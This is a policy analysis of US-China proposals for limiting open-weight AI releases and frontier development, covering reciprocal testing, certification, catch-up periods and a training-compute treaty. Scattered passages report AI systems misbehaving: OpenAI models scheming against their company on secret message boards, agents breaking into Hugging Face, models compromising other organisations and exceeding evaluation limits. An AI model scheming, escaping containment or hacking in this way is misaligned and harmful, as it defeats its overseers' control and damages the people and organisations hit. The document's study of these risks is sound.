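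Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. The blogger thezvi makes a more basic objection in *AI #179 Part 2*, that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model they like and prevent catastrophic misuse. The letter's signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would be sensible for an ordinary product, but nobody can withdraw a published model once it has proved harmful. How much harm such models have done so far is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed.

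### Zuckerberg and the balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the political case for openness in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and criticises the idea that only an "extreme concentration of power" can make AI safe. Platformer quotes him as saying that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. In his view, if everyone has powerful AI, attackers will face equally well-equipped victims, and no company or government can dictate to the rest.

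Recent events have given people reasons to fear depending on a few suppliers. Lambert and Xu complain that Anthropic reduced the abilities of its most advanced model for customers who were using it to improve other models. The June order on Fable 5 shut out foreign users, and a foreign company that had built its business on the model would have had good reason to want its own copy.

Platformer objects that Zuckerberg worries about who will monopolise AI systems but overlooks the danger that people will lose control of them. A balance of power between owners does little good if their systems stop obeying them. It cites recent revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Spreading such systems more widely would let more people study the problem, but the problem could also occur in more places.

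Open weights can also create another kind of dependence, because countries build their own models on them. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund and which was Japan's largest model when it came out in March, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* warns that Beijing could later restrict access to the models it now spreads. Defenders of openness can answer that Japan and Singapore would keep the copies they have, whereas a hosted service can be withdrawn suddenly. But by Lambert's own reasoning they will also need newer models, and Alibaba has just withheld the weights of its best one.

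As an alternative to limits on release, Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government early access to their most powerful models, along with engineers to find and repair weaknesses in important systems, without delaying the public release (PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*). This could work if the government got the model long enough in advance. But if repairs took longer than expected, a developer that refused to delay would publish the weights while hospitals and power companies were still exposed.

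Meta's own conduct shows it accepts that a developer should sometimes hold weights back. Earlier in 2026 it declined to publish the weights of its model Muse Spark, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. It now plans to publish a version of the model, and Zuckerberg says an independent board will approve the company's safety criteria for releases and check that it follows them (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)). Meta wants the company's board to decide when to withhold weights, whereas a joint rule would give that decision to governments.

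Every side of this debate has commercial motives. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly because its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic would gain customers if Washington banned cheap Chinese competitors. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls the discussion extremely opportunistic and thinks its participants sometimes keep it shallow on purpose. These motives are a reason to discount the companies' confidence in their arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

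Lambert's last argument is that a ban would fail. If the United States banned a model that remained legal in China, criminals could still easily get it, and only law-abiding Americans would lose access. He concludes that only a global agreement, "which we aren't close to", could put a ceiling on open models. This is a good argument against an American ban but a poor one against a joint rule. Although not global, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models and so remove much of the problem he describes.

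### The Chinese charge of hegemony

Chinese officials argue that openness benefits poorer and less powerful countries. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said in March that China encourages open source so that AI can become "an international public good". When Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst whom Zhang quotes in the state-run Global Times, says Washington wants to protect its monopoly profits and its power to set the rules. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, contrasts Chinese openness with closed American models and says China will never let any country dominate AI (NDTV Profit).

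American officials have given the charge of hegemony some support. Bessent says that the United States must stay ahead, so a Chinese listener may reasonably suspect that any rule he proposes would serve that purpose. But Beijing is also moving to limit the spread of Chinese weights. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes the two governments as "squeezing from opposite ends of the pipeline". Beijing can't consistently treat every restriction as hegemony while it considers restricting its own weights.

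Beijing can answer that a country may restrict its own companies without accepting another country's restrictions on them. A reciprocal rule would respect this distinction, because each government would regulate only its own developers, but it could still look unfair. If it covered only the publication of weights, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their strongest models almost as before, while Moonshot and Z.ai would have to give up their usual way of releasing theirs. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for limits on hosted models as well, or for access to more American chips.

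### Where the two positions collide

People who want to protect the American lead often see Chinese open-weight models as a threat to it. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that American AI companies regard them as "essentially stolen goods" because of distillation. Officials could tighten chip controls further or label the models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models and wants Washington to help American ones compete instead. Lambert calls the campaign against distillation "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic is trying to get the government to protect its business.

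Amodei denies this and says Anthropic has never called for a ban on open weights. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. He wants to keep the American lead by withholding chips from China and stopping large-scale distillation, but he also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

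The two camps also disagree about chip exports. Nvidia, which signed the letter in favour of open weights, wants looser export controls and argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Amodei wants much tighter controls. If Beijing asked for chips in return for limits on open weights, it would be asking for the concession he is least willing to make.

Who opposed an agreement would depend on which models it covered. A rule that covered only open weights would have little effect on the leading American developers, but Lambert, Meta and the Chinese companies would oppose it. Applying the same tests to hosted models would answer some of their complaints about unequal treatment, but it would also slow the American companies whose speed Bessent wants to protect.

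The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain between the two groups inside the United States. AI companies want permission to cooperate against distillation and other security threats without breaking competition law. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The aim is to win users back from Qwen and DeepSeek, which would make open weights part of the American lead. American companies would then have more to lose from a joint limit on publishing weights than they do now, though they would already be used to outside testing before release.

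## The argument for narrow reciprocal rules on dangerous releases

Some researchers in both countries think Washington and Beijing could agree on rules for a few dangerous releases while competing over everything else in AI. They don't expect the two governments to trust each other or slow their companies down. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who favours common safety guidelines for AI models, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and would rather work on narrow areas of common concern. The argument for a narrow rule starts from the claim that neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have a model that can help them make a biological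 weapon or shut down a power grid.

### The shared interest

Officials in both countries have raised concerns about non-state groups misusing AI. In May Bessent promised a protocol to keep the strongest models from "non-state bad actors". Xiao notes that in July the chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai called for more cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks that abuse AI.

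Either government could pursue this interest alone by restricting its own developers. But if American models refuse to help a criminal, he can try a Chinese one, and vice versa. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors* and gives it as a reason for the two governments to coordinate. Knight and Singer (2026) also argue for common safety baselines in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs article. They cite US government tests in which standard jailbreaks drew harmful answers from a DeepSeek model, R1-0528, 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. These results suggest that a criminal's choice of model can matter a great deal, although R1-0528 dates from 2025 and both countries have released far stronger models since. The main reason to make the rules reciprocal is that each government's rule would be more effective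 if the other had one too.

An American rule alone also becomes less useful as Chinese models improve. Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026 that Chinese models would probably soon match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and pose similar risks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three months later.

Several Chinese scholars accept the premise. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, warn that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Qi Haotian, who replies to Chan in the same Brookings collection, says that preventing such attacks serves China's own security and is not a concession to a rival. But Qi wants rules to target specific misuses and opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, because poorer countries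 need the technology to develop. A Chinese official could agree with him on both points and still reject a rule on publishing weights.

A New York Times column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR*, describes a hypothetical attack on a country's infrastructure by two people in a cave with a laptop, a Starlink terminal and the latest models. With only a laptop for computing, they would need to use the models through a hosted service, which could cut them off. A rule on publishing model weights matters most for gangs with enough money to download the weights and run them on rented servers.

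The argument also makes states and criminals seem easier to separate than they are. In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models for espionage, according to China Books Review's *Before parity*. Either government might want to keep AI hacking skills from criminals while relying on them for its own hackers. A release rule would let both do so, which makes it easier to accept than a limit on training. But neither would want to describe those skills in detail to the other.

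### Comparing tests and announcing policies together

The proposals for acting on this interest range from technical talks to a delay before release. Knight and Singer want the two governments to compare how they test models. Officials would first agree on a short list of severe dangers to both countries. Experts would then discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, and how to test AI agents that write code or browse the web on their own. They would also discuss laboratory trials that measure whether people can make dangerous compounds faster or more accurately with a model's help than with published papers alone. They could share laboratory security rules and ideas for harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones.

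The experts would compare safeguards too, but only those outside the model, such as filters on its answers and restrictions on its use. Knight and Singer exclude methods that require access to a model's inner workings, because those could help a rival build better models. This leaves a large gap for open-weight models, because only safeguards built into the weights have a chance of surviving publication.

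Each government would have to share some of what it knows about testing, but neither would need a new law. If a model did badly, its own government alone would decide what to do. Knight and Singer hope that common standards will influence those decisions, and they cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and, at least on paper, brought many of its rules into line with those in Europe and North America. But China did not have to sacrifice an important industry to impose that ban, whereas several of its leading AI companies win users by publishing their models' weights.

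In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings commentary, 14 July 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander also call for technical experts to meet regularly and compare tests. Each government would then decide for itself whether to test, delay or restrict its own country's models. If their policies came to match, the governments could announce that jointly, as Biden and Xi did when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of that announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy. They think release limits might come up eventually, once the talks have restored some trust.

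MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any exchange of concessions, such as more powerful chips for China in return for limits on its open models. They also think pressing Beijing on open models would be a mistake, because Chinese officials would see this as an attempt to hold back their industry. Under their approach, each government would share some information but make no policy concessions, and the talks would require no new law. Chris McGuire has doubts about the September summit but is more ambitious about what talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that talks should aim for agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities, which they think asks too much.

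Their idea of "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government won't do it properly if it is only making a half-hearted concession. Although Sheehan doesn't expect either side to believe the other's promises, he thinks that after enough meetings, American officials could tell whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a danger, and use this to predict what they might do.

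Sheehan's objection to bargaining is stronger for safety research than for publishing weights. A company can deliberately run a test badly, but it either publishes the weights or doesn't, and withholding them protects the public just as well when the company does so reluctantly. Parallel policies also do nothing to prevent safety arbitrage if Beijing concludes that publication serves its interests. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

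Narrow talks have a fair record of lasting. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues can survive when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024.

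### Standards and certificates

In The Wire China, Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, propose that the two governments set up a working group on open-weight models. Its policy and technical experts would meet regularly to compare concerns and good practices, with advice from leading developers. If that went well, the group would help write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps later set capability limits for closed models as well.

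Loke and Casper think open weights are a good place to start because researchers anywhere can examine a published model and see whether it meets a standard. They also think both governments want open models to succeed and would suffer from a public backlash if one caused a disaster. They argue that the governments should act soon because separate national rules will become harder to align over time. A think tank linked to the Chinese government has already tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks, and CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models.

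Easy inspection of open weights is of limited help because outsiders can examine them only after publication, when it's too late to withdraw them. Before publication, outsiders need the developer's cooperation, just as they do for a closed model. Checks after publication could still show that a developer had tested carelessly or lied about its results, and give both governments a reason to be stricter about its next model.

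Each government would give up some freedom to write its own standards. Loke and Casper don't say what would happen to a model that failed, or how binding the standards would be. A working group would need no treaty or new law, but a government would need legal power to block publication.

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published in Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2026) proposes a way to enforce such standards. A neutral technical body would write tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would run the tests on American and Chinese models and certify those that passed. The US government would require cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that a foreign open-weight model had a certificate before hosting it. China could create a similar system or rely on the American one.

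A Chinese developer whose model failed could still publish it at home, and people could pass copies around. Borders do little to contain such files. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies made 41 per cent of the models that people download from it, according to The Wire China. The duty on cloud companies might do more good than the one on download sites, because many users have to rent hardware to run the strongest models. But a criminal could still rent servers from a company outside the scheme, or rent bare machines without telling the owner what he was running.

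Washington would probably need a new law to impose these duties. MacCarthy says several state laws and a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, take the same general approach of reviewing models before release. Washington would also have to accept certified Chinese models instead of banning them all, and Chinese developers would lose automatic access to American platforms. Washington could pass the law without Beijing's agreement, but the law would still put pressure on Chinese officials. That is in tension with the Brookings commentary, in which MacCarthy and Schonander advise against pressing China on open models.

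### Time for defenders to catch up

*Before parity*, written in April, a month before the Beijing summit, contains the only strictly reciprocal proposal among these. A "defensive catch-up period" would follow when a new model crossed a defined capability threshold above the current state of the art. Washington would seek a promise from Beijing to show the same restraint if a Chinese model overtook America's. The two governments would also declare a joint interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors.

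Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows roughly how such a period could work. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their systems first. By July this programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. After such repairs, a developer could release its model with less danger to the public. A delay helps protect software because companies can fix flaws in weeks or months, but it would do much less against biological weapons.

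No Chinese organisation was in Project Glasswing. *Before parity* suggests that, in return for Chinese restraint, Washington could let some of China's most important companies have their software checked with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the checks, with a cap on how much the model could process. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave access to American models off the agenda, and quote Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. Without such access, Beijing would be promising a delay that did not directly help Chinese defenders, although they would benefit when companies fixed software used worldwide.

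A bigger problem is that if the threshold is always above the current state of the art, the delay applies to the leader but not to companies that catch up later. Suppose an American company withheld a model for three months and a Chinese company finished an equally good one three months after that. The Chinese model would not exceed the state of the art, so its developer could publish the weights immediately. According to *Before parity*, Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. Those months would be the real catch-up period, whatever the two governments agreed. A better rule would set the threshold at a fixed level of danger and hold back the weights of every model above it until defenders had had time to prepare.

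Both governments would give up some speed, and their developers would lose some early revenue. The United States might be able to impose some delays without a new law. Its June order on Fable 5 relied on export controls, and in July it was still limiting the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. But export controls are designed to restrict foreigners' access, so they are an uncertain basis for restricting Americans, and a general waiting period might need legislation. China would have to order its own developers to wait.

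| Proposal | What each government must do | What it gives up | What happens to a model that fails | New law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Singer | Compare ways of testing models and building outer safeguards | Some knowledge of testing | Its own government decides | No |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Hold regular expert talks, choose its own policy and perhaps announce it with the other | Some information, but no policy | Its own government decides | Not for the talks |
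| Loke and Casper (The Wire China) | Join a working group, then help write standards for high-risk open weights | Some freedom over its standards | The authors don't say | Not for the group, but probably for binding standards |
| MacCarthy | US: make platforms require certificates. China: build a similar system or rely on the American one | US: the option of a complete ban. China: automatic access to American platforms | American platforms refuse it, but copies may circulate elsewhere | Probably in the US |
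| *Before parity* | Hold back a model that crosses the threshold while defenders prepare | Speed and early revenue | Its release waits | Perhaps, if the delay is mandatory |

### Safety tests as trade weapons

A government could fail a rival's model to protect its own companies and call the decision a safety measure. Loke and Casper acknowledge the temptation, and recent events suggest it's strong. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models and have restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds, according to Xiao. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of the model. The State Department has told American embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models, MacCarthy writes. Some of these warnings may be accurate, but each also helps a domestic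 industry.

MacCarthy's scheme is the most exposed to this objection, because Washington would apply the platform rule only to foreign models. He sees the danger and compares a ban on Chinese models to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. But he still prefers certification, because without some guarantee of security he expects both governments to shut out each other's models altogether.

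Many American companies would suffer from that. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to an analyst MacCarthy cites. Airbnb and DoorDash reportedly use Chinese models too. Such companies would have reason to complain if auditors failed good models, but they would probably have less influence than the American AI companies that would gain from a ban. A fairer version would require certificates for American open-weight models as well. Researchers in either country could also repeat a disputed test on published weights, but only if they knew exactly what the test was.

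### What a test gives away

Publishing the test also creates a danger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that much of the technology for making AI safer is dual-use, meaning it can also serve harmful purposes. Sheehan thinks that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it. A team that learns which tasks best reveal a model's hacking skill could train its next model on similar tasks.

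The Cold War offers a partly reassuring precedent. American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, including the electronic locks that RAND discusses. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more powerful, but AI safeguards are rarely so easy to separate from performance, since training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. RAND also finds that earlier contacts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate, while a lack of them hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan. This supports starting technical talks before there is anything sensitive to share.

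Sheehan would address the leak problem by weighing a technique's safety gains against its capability gains. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he thinks Washington should want even its adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but negotiators should look for techniques that add much more safety than capability. Knight and Singer would share how to run a test but keep its contents secret. For instance, American experts could explain how they secure a laboratory and choose a harmless substance for a trial without revealing the questions that elicit dangerous advice from a model.

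That probably makes exchanging methods safe enough. But the exchange would not give the two governments a common pass mark, because two laboratories can follow the same procedure with questions of very different difficulty. A binding rule therefore needs more sharing than a dialogue does, and the proposals that would do most to stop a dangerous release are also the most likely to leak information. A neutral body like the one MacCarthy describes could reduce this problem by keeping the questions secret and publishing only the results, if both governments trusted its staff.

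### Models still inside the company

None of these proposals would directly limit what a developer does with a model before releasing it. The incidents of summer 2026 make that a serious omission. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several cases in which models went beyond what their developers or testers intended. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of safety evaluations. A rule on release would not have prevented such accidents, and a rule that required more testing could cause more of them unless developers secured their test systems better.

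The exchanges on testing could help with that. Knight and Singer's laboratory discussions could extend to keeping an agent inside its test environment, and MacCarthy and Schonander already list methods of containing models as a subject for the experts. Xiao proposes that a joint working group discuss incident reporting as well as responsible release. Under all of these proposals, the developer would still decide whether to train or use a dangerous model.

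Supporters of a narrow rule can reasonably answer that it deals with criminals who obtain a model, and that runaway agents need a different rule. But a catch-up period would also lengthen the time when only the developer and its chosen partners had the model. Defenders need that time to fix flaws, but an intelligence agency with the same access could use it to find flaws and keep them secret.

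## The argument for verified limits on frontier development

A release rule applies only when a company wants to let outsiders use its model. By then the model may have existed for months, and spies may have copied its weights, someone inside the company may have misused it, or the model may have done damage on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. People who think release rules come too late therefore want the United States and China to agree on limits that extend to training and research.

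Better security would make theft harder, and better-sealed test systems would contain more runaway agents, without anyone training less. The case for limiting training therefore also rests on the premise that developers can't tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict this, so governments should set the limit low. Z.ai's experience gives the premise some support, because GLM-5.3's hacking skill grew faster in training than the company expected.

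### A treaty to halt the approach to superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. They think superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) would plausibly cause human extinction if its goals differed from ours. Their proposal, which includes a draft treaty, would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers could build it safely. Governments might lift the limits once researchers had years of success at AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

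The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The main limits are on training compute:

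| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The treaty's highest threshold would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much compute as the threshold allows, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times as much. For a permitted run above 10²² FLOP, a company in either country would need the signature of an inspector from the other and would have to let the technical body see its code and data.

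A limit on compute would soon stop restricting what models can do if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about fifteen months. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better methods for building general-purpose models, as well as research that would make violations harder to detect. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Work on specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

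People could also keep using existing models. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop a company from taking the best model available when the treaty began and continuing to improve it. The limit would also apply to anyone who had downloaded the weights of GLM-5.3. But it would not recall those weights, and it would do little to stop people from removing a model's safeguards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining all 753 billion parameters of GLM-5.3 on a billion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the amount that requires approval.

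For future models, the treaty relies mainly on its limits on training. If those limits are low enough, nobody will build a model whose weights are too dangerous to publish, so there will be little need for a separate release rule.

Scher and colleagues say the halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, or AI that can do much of the work of building better AI. After that, they say, governments would also have to control how people run models, which takes more invasive measures. Since they published the proposal in 2025, Chinese companies have published models with strong hacking skills, and AI has begun to speed up its own development, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Limits on training may therefore no longer be enough on their own.

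Other countries could also undo a bargain between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone elsewhere did. They expect nearly all countries to join in response to American and Chinese pressure and offers of security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment and might face sanctions. If one still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the attempt by other means.

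The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of the models for such an agreement, and it shows how hard it is to make limits hold everywhere. Almost every country has joined it, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea joined and then left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these failures and think that even one country building superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their proposed treaty would therefore have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons.

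### Slowing down without stopping

Far more people in the industry support a slower pace than a halt. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI. More than 1,300 employees signed their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges the government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The letter doesn't specify how, as the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, points out in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), so China would have to join an effort whose rules haven't been written.

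In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, propose first defining the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Governments would then give companies that pass it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. They also want China to help write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. They aren't sure, however, that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks.

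Amodei's September essay goes further. He used to think a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of 2023. The growing role of AI in building AI and the Hugging Face break-in changed his mind. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

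His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and examine its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits on unchecked progress. HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* describes one form this could take, a series of checkpoints. For instance, if a model could break out of most ordinary test environments, its developer could not make more capable models without first showing that this one had almost no tendency to do so.

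Amodei leaves China until the third step, though he says the order is flexible. There are four possible levels of agreement, as HK01 sets them out:

1. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
2. Common tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI.
4. A worldwide slowdown or pause.

The second level is a release rule, and only the third and fourth would limit development. Amodei compares the speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which Washington and Moscow capped their missiles without giving them up. He considers a worldwide pause unlikely. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed that American law include a speed limit of its own.

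The Center for American Progress asked for less in a proposal published shortly before the September talks. It wanted the two governments to set up an emergency line, define a "genuine security threat" from AI, and start a working group on how each was using tests and restrictions to pace development. It also wanted them to declare that research on alignment and control should be public, and their presidents to issue a joint statement on the risk of losing control of AI. The September summit produced the incident channel and a promise of further talks, but neither government's text mentions pacing.

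The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from the Chinese side. In late August the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers widely read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine threats and mere technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second condition, because it restricted American models that summer but not Chinese ones. The Center also suggests that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to discuss pacing, because an out-of-control American model could cause enough chaos in China to threaten the party's rule. These are guesses about Beijing's thinking, but American negotiators would lose little by testing them.

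### The cost of waiting

The most obvious objection to slowing down is that people would lose benefits AI might have brought. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* asks whether anyone would tell a man with advanced cancer that his treatment had to wait because it broke a committee's speed limit. Amodei takes this objection seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

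If he is right about the cures, a delay of a year or two would be harmful, and a halt of several decades far more so. The exemption for specialised systems would preserve some of the benefits, but general-purpose models might lead to cures that specialised ones would not. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI. They answer that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no other industry is allowed to take such a risk.

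The argument then depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. This shows that the fear is common among experts, but not that it is accurate. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that a large enough catastrophe can justify any pause, and that the people who want the pause are the ones who say how large the catastrophe would be. Readers who put the risk far below 10 per cent have good reason to reject a halt lasting decades. They could still accept a short delay at a particular checkpoint, which would sacrifice much less and could end once the developer had passed the test.

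### The power to set the pace

A government with the power to stop training runs can also use it to favour its friends and watch its critics. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would centralise AI infrastructure and involve tracking researchers, and that an authoritarian government could abuse both. They think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would see the treaty as adding surveillance to guard against a remote danger. The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small companies as well as the leading developers.

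Amodei's plan gives companies a larger role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially while Anthropic is winning the race. The New Indian Express warns that compulsory certificates could preserve the companies' current ranking. It also contrasts bank examiners, who work for the regulator, with the plan's evaluators, whom the AI company itself would invite and contract. A law could fix that by having the government appoint and pay the evaluators.

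The same article notes that every measure for slowing China would also slow India. Under the treaty, India would have to accept limits that only Washington and Beijing could veto, or lose access to AI chips. Giving other countries early seats on the council would make this easier to accept, but each new member would add another veto.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that even the standards it wants competitors to copy are "woefully inadequate". Amodei replies that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that they must stay in the race because authoritarian states would otherwise build powerful AI first.

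### The answer from both capitals

Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. Bessent had already ruled out a pause because China would not pause. Trump later talked of "moderate regulations" but didn't mention the speed of development, so the American refusal to pause still stands.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes Bessent's reasoning. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would also slow somewhat. On these estimates, Washington could limit development and keep most of its lead, with or without an agreement.

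Beijing has rejected Amodei's terms more clearly than it has rejected a slower pace. Amodei wants chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to widen the American lead over the next three to five years and make room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that spreading "threat narratives" would disrupt AI governance, according to World Journal's *美大佬喊「AI煞車」 環時：新冷戰劇本 為遏制中國發展*. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, accepted that Amodei's essay reflected growing risks but also saw hostility to China in it.

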